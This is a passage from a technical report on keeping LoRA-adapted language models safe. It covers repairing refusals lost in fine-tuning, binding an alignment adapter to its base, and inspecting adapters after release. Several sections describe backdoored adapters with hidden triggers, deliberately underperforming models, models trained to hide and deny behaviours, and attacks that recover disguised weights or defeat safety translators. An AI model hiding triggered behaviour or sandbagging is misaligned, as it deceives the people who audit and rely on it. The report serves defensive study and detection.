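| *You Snooze, You Lose* | Eight specialist subjects, average | 71.39% | 53.71% |

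The tests counted harmful answers differently, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. In the same paper, and with the same settings, the method worked well on one model and failed on another. CSULoRA also did poorly in *You Snooze, You Lose*, where it reduced attack success only from 54.14% to 43.63%, and Safe Pruning LoRA reached 46.78%. Every row after the first comes from researchers presenting a competing method, who had little reason to tune this one carefully. Even so, the failures are too frequent for C to rely on a published figure.

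Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) did not propose a rival repair method in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, and their results suggest why projection is unreliable. They studied five Llama and Qwen models. In one experiment they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the parts of the update that lay along the main alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did the mathematics score. Removing randomly chosen directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and did less damage to the mathematics. Any change along the main alignment directions seems to have a large effect, good or bad. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accepts that safety and general learning overlap in the ordinary weights, and proposes representing the weights differently so that the two separate more cleanly.

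Projection has another problem in the running example, where $V$ is B's adapter itself and has rank 16. Published tests computed $V$ from full checkpoints, whose differences have nearly full rank. In a matrix 8,192 wide, an unrelated task update would have only about 0.2% (16/8,192) of its sum of squares in $V$'s 16 directions, so projection would delete nearly everything the medical adapter had learned. The CSULoRA formula would shrink most of it to about 5% of its size. C would need a different reference for $V$, such as a full fine-tune of the same base.

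### Protecting refusals during training

SaLoRA prevents the damage instead of repairing it. Before training starts, Li and colleagues run about 300 harmful requests with safe responses through the aligned model and record the main directions $U$ of each layer's output. They then filter everything that the new adapter produces:

$$h = Wx + (I - UU^\top)\,BAx$$

The filter removes any part of the adapter's output that lies along $U$, so training can't overwrite the signals the model uses when it refuses. The full method also subtracts the adapter's starting value, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. When Llama 2 7B Chat was trained on Alpaca, 3.5% of its answers were unsafe with SaLoRA and 23.7% with ordinary LoRA. The preparation took about 7 minutes, and training took 3 hours with either method.

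Li and colleagues used 70% of AdvBench to find the directions and the other 30% to test the result, so the test requests closely resembled the ones used to build the filter. SaLoRA has done poorly in other tests. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues measured attack success rates of 40.58% on Llama and 54.62% on Gemma, where it did worse than ordinary LoRA. They gave the method 64 safety examples instead of 300, and their training data included unsafe answers. *You Snooze, You Lose* found that SaLoRA made almost no difference, with an attack success rate of 54.48% against 54.14% for the untreated adapter.

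A simpler way to protect refusals is to mix safety examples into the task data. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, this gave the best result of the methods compared, cutting attack success from 71.39% to 2.00%. But the number of examples matters, and when *Safe LoRA* added only about ten to the 50,000 in Alpaca, attack success stayed at 80%. If C trains its own medical adapter, it should start with this method and use hundreds or thousands of safety examples.

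### Adding safety back afterwards

C often won't have trained the task adapter and can't change how someone else did. It can still add something to the finished file.

SafeMERGE blends a safety adapter into the task adapter, but only in the layers where the task adapter has moved away from the alignment directions. Djuhera and colleagues train the safety adapter once, on at most 2,500 examples, and use the Safe LoRA comparison to find those layers. For the Llama 2 mathematics adapter, the method reduced unsafe answers from 27.8% to 7.5%, while the mathematics score went from 27.4 to 27.0. For Llama 3.1, unsafe answers fell from 28.3% to 8.8%, below the original model's rate.

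LSSF adds a safety component, rather than an adapter, back to the fine-tuned model. Zhou and colleagues estimate this component by comparing the aligned model with a deliberately weakened copy, and keep only the part that lies along directions the aligned model uses when it refuses. In the news experiment, refusals on AdvBench rose from 9% to 100% for Qwen2.5 and from 4% to 100% for Llama 3.1, and classification accuracy changed by at most one point.

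Selecting the right part of the component seems to matter. RESTA, an earlier method that adds the whole component, restored refusals only to 51% in the same experiment on Llama 3.1 and reduced accuracy from 86% to 69%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety occupies its own directions, separate from general ability, which contradicts Ponkshe and colleagues. The disagreement may come partly from the tasks. Sorting news uses little of a model's ability, so it would hardly show damage that a mathematics test would reveal. LSSF also requires someone to make and store a model with weakened safeguards, and that model needs as much protection as any other hazardous file.

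The simplest option is to blend a whole safety adapter with a whole task adapter. Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, did this on Llama 2 7B Chat, with a task adapter that they had trained to be excessively obedient. They recorded the share of answers to harmful requests that GPT-4 gave the worst possible rating:

| Weight on the safety adapter | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
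|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful answers | 44.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 32.9% | 2.0% |

Most of the improvement came between 0.3 and 0.4, possibly because many requests crossed a refusal threshold at about the same weight. Someone who tested only 0.1 and 0.2 would have concluded that the safety adapter barely worked. At 0.4 the model also began refusing harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Gudipudi and colleagues describe 0.3 as the balanced setting, but at that weight the model gave the worst possible answer to a third of harmful requests, so it isn't fit for C to sell. Gated safety adapters also address this trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

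### Translating a finished adapter into a safer one

*You Snooze, You Lose* proposes training a separate network that takes an unsafe adapter's weights and outputs a safer adapter. The researchers trained 80 specialist adapters in eight subjects, each once with safety examples and once without, then trained the network on these pairs. Someone who later downloads an unfamiliar adapter can convert it in one pass, without training data.

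The pairs also show why one fixed correction doesn't work for every adapter. The changes that turned unsafe adapters into their safe versions were almost unrelated across subjects, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

Translation reduced average attack success from about 70% to 13% across seven base models of up to 72 billion parameters. The translated adapters' answers to ordinary specialist questions stayed about 88% similar to the originals, and accuracy fell by 3.7 points. When the researchers left a subject out of the training, attack success on it rose by at most 7 points.

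The translator worked less well on other people's adapters. Across 14 adapters from the Hugging Face Hub, harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Two adapters became slightly worse, and 61 of 1,000 answers changed from safe to harmful. The translator also does not protect against a publisher who has a copy of it and designs an adapter to defeat it. In one such test, the translated adapter answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% without the tampering.

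Translation has an advantage for C because it starts from a bare base, as in the running example. A translated medical adapter would have its own refusals, so a request that named only that adapter would reach a model with some refusals, but without the rest of B's alignment.

### What each repair requires

| Repair | When someone applies it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA, CSULoRA, Safe Pruning LoRA | After training | Base and aligned weights |
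| SafeMERGE | After training | Base and aligned weights, and a safety adapter |
| SaLoRA | During training | Aligned model and about 300 harmful requests with safe responses |
| LSSF | After training | Aligned model, a weakened copy and harmful requests |
| Blending with a safety adapter | After training | Two adapters for the same model |
| Weight translation | After training | A translator trained for that exact base |
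| Mixing in safety examples | During training | The task data and safety data |

A publisher who has only an aligned model can't compute $V$, which rules out the methods in the first two rows. Anyone making adapters for Qwen 3 32B is in this position. Such a publisher can still use SaLoRA, LSSF or mixed safety data.

A publisher who has only A's bare base is in a harder position, because the base has no refusals for SaLoRA to protect or LSSF to restore. The practical choices are to mix safety examples into the training data or to use a translator, if somebody has made one for A's base. B could help by giving task-adapter publishers a test copy of the alignment adapter, so that they could train with it switched on and find interference before C does.

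None of these repairs deals reliably with an adapter built to cause harm. Hidden behaviour can survive merging and blending, and two adapters that look harmless alone can be harmful together. C should accept adapters only from publishers it can identify, and inspect the files as an additional check.

### A test plan for 12 task adapters

Suppose that C offers 12 task adapters and lets customers use one or two at a time with B's alignment adapter. The number of combinations is

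$$12 + \frac{12 \times 11}{2} = 12 + 66 = 78$$

Stored as single files, with every adapter at rank 16, they would take up about 89 GB.

C can run a basic test of all 78 in about eight hours, plus time to grade the answers. This assumes 330 harmful requests for each, 500 tokens per answer (about 13 million tokens in total), and 441 tokens per second, the lowest speed in the Punica test on eight GPUs. C should grade the answers with a classifier or a judging model rather than by searching for refusal phrases, since the grading method can change the result severalfold. The requests should include some that exploit each adapter's subject. *You Snooze, You Lose* used 50 for each subject, because a medical adapter may refuse general harmful requests and still give dangerous medical answers.

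A full evaluation also covers needless refusals, task accuracy, multi-turn conversations and attempts to trick the model, and C may not be able to run all of that 78 times. As the catalogue grows, C will have to test a sample of the combinations. Allowing three adapters at once would add 220 combinations, and 100 adapters used one or two at a time would make 5,050.

Random samples are poor at finding rare failures. If 3 of the 66 pairs are dangerous and C tests 20 pairs at random, the chance of missing all three is

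$$\frac{46 \times 45 \times 44}{66 \times 65 \times 64} \approx 33\%$$

C can do better by first measuring how much of the alignment each task adapter uses up. It keeps the task adapter at full strength, turns B's adapter down in steps, and notes the strength at which refusals start to fail. In the toy example, B's adapter alone fails at a strength of 0.33, since 0.33 × 3 is about 1. With a task adapter that subtracts 1.2, it fails at 0.73. Two such adapters would each pass at full strength, but together they leave a score of 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 and the model answers. The separate measurements predict this:

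$$0.73 + 0.73 - 0.33 = 1.13$$

The pair would need B's adapter at more than full strength. Real layers won't follow this sum exactly, so C should use it only to decide which pairs to test first. C could run the full evaluation on all 12 single adapters, on the 38 pairs that include at least one of the four weakest adapters, and then on a random 10 of the remaining 28 pairs. If any of those 10 fails, the prediction is unreliable and C should test the other 18.

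The safest rule for the server is to allow only the combinations on a list of those that passed, and return an error for everything else. Some combinations should never be on the list:

- any task adapter without B's alignment adapter, unless it has passed the same safety tests alone
- any adapter that its publisher trained for a different base, or for a different version of A's base
- any pair whose harmful-answer rate exceeds a limit that C set before testing
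- any blend with weights that the customer chooses, because a change from 0.4 to 0.3 can remove most of the protection

C should retest combinations that only just pass, using new requests, because a few of the 78 results will look better than they should by luck. When B releases a new version of the alignment adapter, C has to repeat all 78 tests, because every combination includes it. A new version of one task adapter affects only 12 tests, one with no other task adapter and 11 that pair it with each of the others.

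## Tying the adapter to the base, and making the base safer alone

C's list of approved combinations applies only to the exact files that C tested. A and B can tie those files together with version checks, signatures or special hardware, and A can also make the base less dangerous in case someone runs it alone. Apple provides the best record of how hard such a tie is to maintain. It let app developers attach adapters to its on-device language model in 2025 and dropped the adapters in 2026.

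### Apple's adapters for app developers

Apple's on-device model has about 3 billion parameters, which Apple compressed to 2 bits each, or roughly 0.75 GB in total. Developers could teach it a new skill by training a rank-32 LoRA adapter with Apple's toolkit. Each adapter took up about 160 MB, according to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, so one adapter added about a fifth to the model's size. B's adapter adds only 0.3% to A's base.

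Each adapter worked with only one version of the model. The toolkit wrote an identifier for its copy of the base into the adapter, and the operating system checked that identifier against the model on the device. In August 2025, developers testing an early release of macOS 26 reported that their adapters trained but wouldn't load, apparently because Apple had updated the model but not yet the toolkit. An app with customers on several model versions needed an adapter for each version. Apple advised developers to keep the adapters on a server so each device could download only the one that matched its model.

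Any member of Apple's developer programme could train and test an adapter, but shipping one in an app required an "entitlement", a permission requested from Apple. *Foundation Models Custom Adapter Diagnostics*, an unofficial troubleshooting guide, explains that an adapter would not load in a released app if the entitlement was missing from the app's signed provisioning profile, the file that authorises the app to run. Developers still had to test each adapter's quality and safety themselves.

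These were task adapters, and the system's alignment was in the model underneath. Apple kept its guardrails separate from the adapter, and *SystemLanguageModel* describes them as controls that flag sensitive content in the model's input and output. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* reports, though, that Apple's own adapters for features such as summarising included some safety data. If an operating-system update left an app without a matching adapter, the app was expected to fall back to the base model. That fallback is tolerable for a task adapter but not for B's alignment adapter.

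The programme lasted one generation of the operating system. In the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer asked in June 2026 whether a toolkit for OS 27 was coming and was told, without a reason, that adapters would not be supported from OS 27 onwards. *Apple Foundation Models in appleOS 27* (2026) records that OS 27 also brought new models, which Apple built with Google. Apple lists three versions of the on-device model across the two generations: one for releases 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. The toolkit page shows one final toolkit for the whole of OS 26, so it is unclear how adapters were meant to keep up with the model change at 26.4.

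B should expect the same upkeep. If A released three versions of its base, B would have to train and test three alignment adapters, the publishers of C's 12 task adapters would have to retrain them for each new version, and C would have 234 combinations to test instead of 78. B also depends on A's plans, because an adapter is useless without its base. C is better placed than Apple's developers were. It holds A's files on its own servers, so it can keep an old base running until the new pair has passed its tests, whereas an iPhone owner who updates the operating system gets the new model at once.

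### Version checks, signatures and loaders

Apple's version check stopped an adapter from running on the wrong base, but the base could still run without an adapter, which was fine for task adapters. With an alignment adapter, the base must not run unless the right adapter is present. Identifiers and signatures can't enforce this alone, but a loader needs them to recognise the right adapter.

A version identifier is only a line of text, so a mislabelled base will pass the check. A hash is more reliable. It is a short fingerprint that software computes from every bit of a file, so changing a single weight changes the hash. If B records the hash of A's base in its release, C's server can detect a damaged download, an altered file or the wrong version. The server will also reject a 4-bit copy of the correct base, because the bits are different. B should therefore publish a hash for every format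 it has tested and no others.

Anyone who can replace a file can usually replace the hash stored beside it. A cryptographic signature prevents this. B keeps a private key, publishes a matching public key, and signs a short statement about the pair:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{B}\big(H(\text{base}),\; H(\text{adapter}),\; \text{version}\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash and $\sigma$ is the signature. Only someone with B's private key can produce $\sigma$, and anyone with the public key can check it. B should sign both hashes together, because a signature on the adapter alone would stay valid if someone attached the adapter to a different base. The check would also catch someone replacing the adapter at run time with another of the same name.

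A signature proves who published a file, but not how the model behaves. A careless publisher can sign a bad adapter, and an old version's signature stays valid even after B fixes its faults in a newer one. The existing signatures also don't cover a merged checkpoint, because it matches neither the adapter's hash nor the base's, so C would have to sign it with its own key.

The loader enforces these checks: it verifies the signature, loads both files and stops if either is missing or wrong. Reading every byte of a 140 GB base at 1 GB per second adds a little over two minutes to each start. The checks protect C from its own mistakes and from an intruder who can change the files but not the loader. They don't stop someone from opening the base in a different program, and A's base is in a standard format that many programs can read. Apple's checks were harder to avoid because Apple also controls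 the operating system.

### Encrypted weights in trusted hardware

A can stop C from running the base alone only if C never holds a readable copy. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor whose contents even the machine's administrator can't read. A could send C an encrypted base and release the decryption key to this environment only after the hardware had proved which software it was running. If A approved only a loader that always applies B's adapter, C could serve the pair but couldn't run the base alone.

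The main obstacle is size. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* that the secure memory available to an application on phones and similar devices is typically about 10 MB. B's adapter alone is 40 times larger. Some recent data-centre GPUs, including NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations, can protect their own memory, so a service could keep both the base and the adapter in protected memory. Casper and colleagues doubt that locking a model to particular hardware will be useful outside niche applications, because the hardware is specialised and many developers can't afford it. They were considering it as a step towards public release, but it could work in a niche such as one commercial host under contract to one supplier.

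For devices without such GPUs, researchers have tried to disguise the weights instead. The secure part of the processor adds a mask to each matrix and hands the masked matrix to the ordinary GPU, which does the expensive multiplication. With a low-rank mask $PQ$, the secure part can then remove the mask's effect cheaply:

$$\tilde{W} = W + PQ, \qquad \tilde{W}x - P(Qx) = Wx$$

The GPU receives only $\tilde{W}$. The mask has the same form as a LoRA adapter, so subtracting it takes little compute, just as adding an adapter does. Other schemes reorder or rescale the columns of $W$, or change a few of its entries.

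These disguises have protected weights poorly in tests. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, tested five published schemes and a combination of their techniques on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. An attacker who used the disguised weights unchanged got about 40% accuracy on average. The attack that Zhou and colleagues developed raised this to about 90%, almost the same as the 91.1% for unprotected weights. An attacker who trained the public base on the same small sample of data, without ever seeing the private weights, reached 62.5%. Changing the masks more often could make recovery easier, because the attacker then saw the same weights in several disguises.

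Zhou and colleagues also proposed a stronger disguise, which brought the attacker back to about 62%. They tested it only against their existing attack and do not claim that it is secure in general. It was also slow, with their prototype taking about 0.9 seconds to run one layer of BERT, a small language model with 12 layers. In all these tests, the private model was a fine-tuned version of a public one, so the attacker could compare the two. A base that A had never published would not allow this comparison and might be harder to recover.

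| Tie | What it prevents | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | Loading the adapter onto the wrong base by mistake | Anyone who edits the text |
| Hash | Use of damaged or altered files | Anyone who can also replace the hash |
| Signature on the pair | Forged adapters and unnoticed swaps | Anyone whose software skips the check |
| Loader that stops without the adapter | Accidental use of the base alone | Anyone who runs a different program |
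| Encrypted base in trusted hardware | The host running the base alone | Anyone who breaks the hardware or finds a readable copy |

All of these measures constrain only people who use the approved software or hardware. Once A publishes a readable base, anyone can run it and bypass both B's signature and A's encryption.

### Bases that fail without a key

A could also deliberately damage the base so that a readable copy is of little use without the missing part. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of image models, calls this model locking and finds it much less developed than methods for proving who owns a model.

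The design closest to the running example is by researchers at Samsung. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, move the most important part of each base matrix into the adapter. They apply the singular value decomposition to $W$ itself, take the four largest pieces, which together form $L$, and subtract them:

$$\tilde{W} = W - L, \qquad \tilde{W} + (L + BA) = W + BA$$

The supplier distributes $\tilde{W}$, and an authorised adapter contains $L$ as well as its usual correction. Together they produce exactly the same model as the ordinary base and adapter. Without the adapter, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 120 for GPT-2 and by 8,793 for Llama 3, and GPT-2 answered a prompt by repeating the word "a". With the adapter, there was no measurable change. On an image model, the extra pieces added less than 1% to the computation and running time.

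Further training repaired much of the damage when Ahn and colleagues tested it on the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. They scored how well the model's pictures matched their captions. The original scored 0.267 and the locked model 0.118. After one pass through 100,000 training examples, the locked model scored 0.231. Ahn and colleagues count this as successful protection, but the training recovered about three-quarters of the loss, and a longer run might have recovered more.

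Locking also complicates stacking. If C stacked two adapters that both contained $L$, the sum would include it twice:

$$(W - L) + (L + \Delta_{\text{align}}) + (L + \Delta_{\text{task}}) = W + L + \Delta_{\text{align}} + \Delta_{\text{task}}$$

The model would then have twice the intended amount of its strongest components. A and B can avoid this by putting $L$ only in the alignment adapter. This also means that a task adapter used without the alignment adapter produces nonsense instead of unsafe answers. Ahn and colleagues keep part of the adapter as a key in secure hardware. For B's adapter, that key would be about 100 MB, which is again too large for the secure memory on most devices.

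AdaLoc, a method by Wang and colleagues, uses part of the base as the key. It sets the most influential 5% of the weights to zero and gives their values only to authorised users. An image classifier scored 88.88% on a 100-category test with the key and 1.02% without it, about the same as guessing. The lock also survived authorised updates, because every update changes only the weights in the key. With three older methods, people without the key could get between 76% and 87% accuracy after the owner fine-tuned the locked model for the same task. Without the key, someone with a fifth of the training data could raise the AdaLoc model's accuracy only from 1.02% to 6.1%, though on an easier test the figure reached 28.3%.

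Restricting updates to the key lowered scores on some language tasks. On a set of social-media posts, one model scored 66.2%, compared with 74.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested only classifiers, and warn that abilities may be spread more widely across the weights in generative models. At 5%, the key for A's base would be about 7 GB, many times the size of B's adapter.

Wang and colleagues also argue that an ordinary LoRA adapter can't serve as a lock, because it adds to a network that works without it. LoREnc avoids this problem by first removing part of the base. B can't do that alone, because A would have to prepare the damaged base, distribute only that version and keep the original private. Locking a new copy achieves nothing if the original is already public.

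A perfect lock would stop outsiders from using the base, but it would not make the base safe. A customer with a valid key has the complete model and can still train its refusals away or pass the key on. *Locket* (2025) rejects secret keys for this reason. Instead, a service holds the model and attaches adapters that make it refuse whatever a client has not paid for. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) uses keys with a LoRA-tuned model, but describes itself as a way to prevent unauthorised use rather than a form of encryption, and recommends controlling access at the service.

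### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the base

A can remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, which protects the base without relying on any loader or key. A model that never learned a subject can't explain it from memory, whether or not B's adapter is on.

The best-known test of making a base model safer by filtering its training data is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study in which O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats. Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. For Olmo 3's base, that would be less than half a day on the machines that trained it. The resulting models had much less knowledge of the subject and resisted thousands of steps of further training meant to restore it. But the filter also discarded many harmless documents.

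Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrower scientific topics and for behaviors such as toxicity or answering harmful requests, so A can't use filtering to make a base that refuses such requests. Filtering by subject also can't separate some skills, since defending a computer network takes much the same knowledge as attacking it. Wallace and colleagues found that the filter they examined for gpt-oss had little effect, and developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to work out why.

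The strongest objection to filtering is that a user can supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a textbook or paper with the answer. Many assistants now search the web themselves. This limits what filtering can achieve, but someone still has to find the right document, and human experts are better at that than novices. Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models, but know of no direct test on large ones. They add that some methods for making a trained model forget a subject protected against this use of documents until further training undid them.

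C's own task adapters could also weaken the filter. For example, a microbiology adapter trained for a hospital on ordinary research papers might restore part of what A left out. C should therefore test each task adapter on the filtered subjects, and A should tell B and C what those subjects are.

A has to decide all this before base training begins. If the filter missed too much, A may learn this only at the end of the run and have to start again. It is also unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from a few examples, need stricter filters.

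### Training the base to resist change

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a finished model hard to modify. In TAR, a well-known method, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated tampering attempts during training so that the model's safeguards would survive real ones.

Developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers test them, the best last only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and ordinary safety training often fails within dozens. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. One likely reason outside tests give worse results is that TAR and similar methods prepare the model for a narrow range of modifications, and outside testers try others. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that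 lasted that long would not necessarily stop an attacker.

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) argues that training weights to resist further training is self-defeating, because an attacker can undo the resistance with the same information the defender used to create it. It instead proposes replacing parts of the model with components that don't affect ordinary use but make further training slower, less stable and more demanding of memory for everyone, including people who know exactly how the method works. Casper and colleagues are less pessimistic about the older approach, and suggest that resistance might last longer if developers built it in during pretraining.

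Neither approach fits a base and a separate adapter well. Tamper resistance in B's adapter would protect its refusals, but a host can leave the adapter out. A's base has no trained refusals to protect, only gaps in knowledge, and filtering has a better record of preserving those gaps. A base that resists further training would also make B's work harder, because training a LoRA adapter requires passing gradients back through the frozen base. A would have to lend B an unprotected copy and then check that the finished adapter worked on the protected one.

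### Ties for a closed service, a device and a public download

In a closed service, C holds the weights and customers see only the answers. The most likely failure is a mistake by C, which can be handled by signing the base and adapter as a pair and using a loader that stops when B's adapter is missing. If A doesn't trust C to keep the adapter on, or wants to keep the base secret, it can require encrypted weights on GPUs with protected memory. Locking the base adds little here unless A expects copies of the weights to leak.

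On a device, the owner has the files and plenty of time. A check built into the operating system will stop most people, and a locked base will slow down some of the rest, but the research on disguised weights gives little reason to trust either for long. The more common danger is an update that changes the base but not the adapter. Apple avoided the worst of this by putting the alignment in the base and using adapters only for tasks, and other device makers should do the same. If B's adapter has to supply the alignment, the maker should merge it into the base before shipping, or deliver each new base and its adapter in a single update that installs neither if one is missing.

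For a public download, hashes and signatures help honest users get the right pair, and a loader with safe defaults helps them keep it together. Locking the base is pointless if the adapter is also public, since everyone then has the key. Filtering the training data is the only measure described here that still has an effect when someone deliberately discards the adapter, and it covers only the subjects A chose before training. A should therefore filter the few subjects where misuse could do the most damage, and test the base alone with relevant documents in the prompt before publishing it.

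## Inspecting, updating and withdrawing an adapter after release

Firm B will probably find faults in its adapter after release, as software publishers usually do. Because the alignment is in a separate file, B can correct it without reissuing A's base, and other people can examine exactly what B added. But a corrected file helps only the people who install it, and the tools for reading an adapter work best on adapters trained for one narrow purpose.

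### Turning a weight difference into words

B's file already contains the whole weight difference, but 207 million numbers tell a reader nothing until someone translates them.

One translation starts from the singular value decomposition. If $m$ is the signal entering a matrix, the adapter adds this to the output:

$$\Delta W\, m = \sigma_1 (v_1^\top m)\, u_1 + \sigma_2 (v_2^\top m)\, u_2 + \cdots$$

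Each $v_i$ is a pattern the change responds to, and $u_i$ is the direction it adds to the output when that pattern is present. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, estimated how a small push along each $u_i$ would alter the model's final predictions to get a ranked list of words for each direction. They used four directions from each of two matrices per layer. For A's base, with 80 layers, that would make 640 lists, few enough for another language model to read.

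Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this on copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that contained backdoors, meaning hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. One copy mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to prompts with the trigger and in none of its other answers. The combined word list put "whale" first, although nobody had shown the model its trigger. For 11 of 12 such models, the best version of the method ranked a word for the hidden behaviour among its first ten. A real inspector would have a harder job, because the researchers knew which words to look for.

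A different approach compares the models while they run. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave the original and the fine-tuned model 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their internal signals $h$ at each of the first few positions $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average over texts of } \big(h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\big)$$

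This average often indicated the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. An AI agent that received the translated differences and could ask the models five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 test models. An agent without the differences identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

*Diff Mining* (2026) needs only the probabilities that the two models give to each next word, so an inspector can use it without seeing any weights. In the comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues, it detected ordinary backdoors as well as any other method. But methods that compare outputs and internal signals missed backdoors under some of the disguises they tried, methods that compare weights missed them under others, and no method worked against every disguise.

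### Why B's adapter is harder to read than a task adapter

Minder and colleagues could easily tell what a model had been trained on when the training covered one narrow thing, such as a false fact about baking. They found little or no trace of the training in models with broad chat training. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the narrow training also hid its subject from their agents. B's adapter comes from broad, varied training, so this method may reveal very little about it.

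C's task adapters are better candidates for this kind of inspection. Minder and colleagues could still identify the subject of narrow fine-tuning when they compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original base, even though that difference also included all the chat training. C could therefore inspect its medical adapter together with B's.

Inspection may also fail to show whether a trigger switches off an adapter's refusals. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained two LoRA adapters on the same prompts, one that stopped refusing when a trigger appeared and a harmless one that always refused. Words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked equally high for both. An inspector who found these words in B's adapter would learn only that it affects refusals, which B has already announced. Better tools may come. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a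 way to turn differences in internal signals into sentences, but leaves the comparison of models before and after safety training to future work.

### Making the model describe its own adapter

An inspector can also train a second adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about how its training changed it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, did this with thousands of small adapters, each of which made a model talk about one topic after a secret code. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers about the hidden topic scored 4.76 for one Qwen model, compared with 1.21 when the researchers asked the model directly. The method never found the code itself in 100 attempts on each of five models. It also failed to carry over between kinds of behaviour, as the same inspection adapter scored 1.25 when summarising news stories that a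 model had learned.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much broader results in *Introspection Adapters* by training on hundreds of models with many kinds of known behaviour. They used Llama 3.3 70B, which is about the size of A's base. Their main test used 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a worrying behaviour and deny it. An AI investigator with the introspection adapter included the behaviour in its ten guesses in 59% of cases, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

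The gain is small, and the adapter often reports behaviours that aren't there. According to *Diff Mining*, an earlier team classified only one of five models correctly when trying to identify which were deliberately underperforming on certain tests. With the introspection adapter, 33.0% of answers from the two deliberately underperforming models described something of the kind, but so did 15.8% of answers from comparable models that weren't underperforming deliberately. C could use that gap to choose which task adapters to examine first, though it is too small to show that a particular adapter is at fault. A or B would need substantial resources to build the method once for A's base, but could then apply it to every adapter for that base with little further effort.

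### Scanning adapters for backdoors without running them

A site with hundreds of thousands of adapters can't interrogate each one, so researchers have looked for signs of tampering in the numbers alone. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. One of them is the share of the largest singular value:

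$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \cdots + \sigma_r}$$

$E$ is the largest value divided by the sum of the values, so it is 0.8 for values of 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 for values of 4, 3 and 3. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response should need only a few strong directions, while an ordinary task spreads over more. After training on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters, the detector correctly classified all 100 new adapters, half of them backdoored. It did this for three model families of 2 to 3 billion parameters.

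The detector raised no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6%, which would mean almost 6,000 false alarms in a scan of 100,000 such adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assumed that the attacker would not try to avoid the detector, and they needed a new set of labelled adapters for each model family.

That second requirement matters a great deal. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes a different statistic that separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the 7-billion-parameter version, it ranked a random backdoored adapter above a random clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A threshold set for rank 16 missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. An adapter's configuration file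 lists its rank, so a scanner can at least choose the threshold for that rank.

Lelle got more reliable results by running the adapters with varied phrases in front of ordinary prompts and looking for unusual jumps in the answers. The same settings worked on the larger Qwen model and on a small Llama model. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the test still caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters on the original model, with no false alarms. However, one of its two measures failed completely against a different kind of trigger.

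C can use a weight scan to reject some bad adapters early. An adapter that passes still needs the behavioural tests on the actual combination, partly because nobody has published a calibrated scanner for a 70-billion-parameter base like A's.

### Who receives version 2

Suppose B learns a month after release that its adapter gives unsafe advice about medicine doses when people ask in Portuguese. B retrains the adapter and prepares version 2.

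First, B should check what else has changed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used two methods of describing differences between models to compare a preview of Google's Gemini with a stable release, and both found differences that Google hadn't documented. But in another model, which had learned to assume that its user was a woman, both methods missed this main change and reported only side effects of the training. B therefore also needs to test directly for the Portuguese fault, and should repeat the test on every later version.

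How far the fix spreads depends on how people run the assistant. The numbers below are invented and cover 1,000 organisations one month after version 2 comes out.

| How they run it | Organisations | On version 2 | Still on version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through C's service | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| From separate files | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| From a merged copy | 100 | 20 | 80 |

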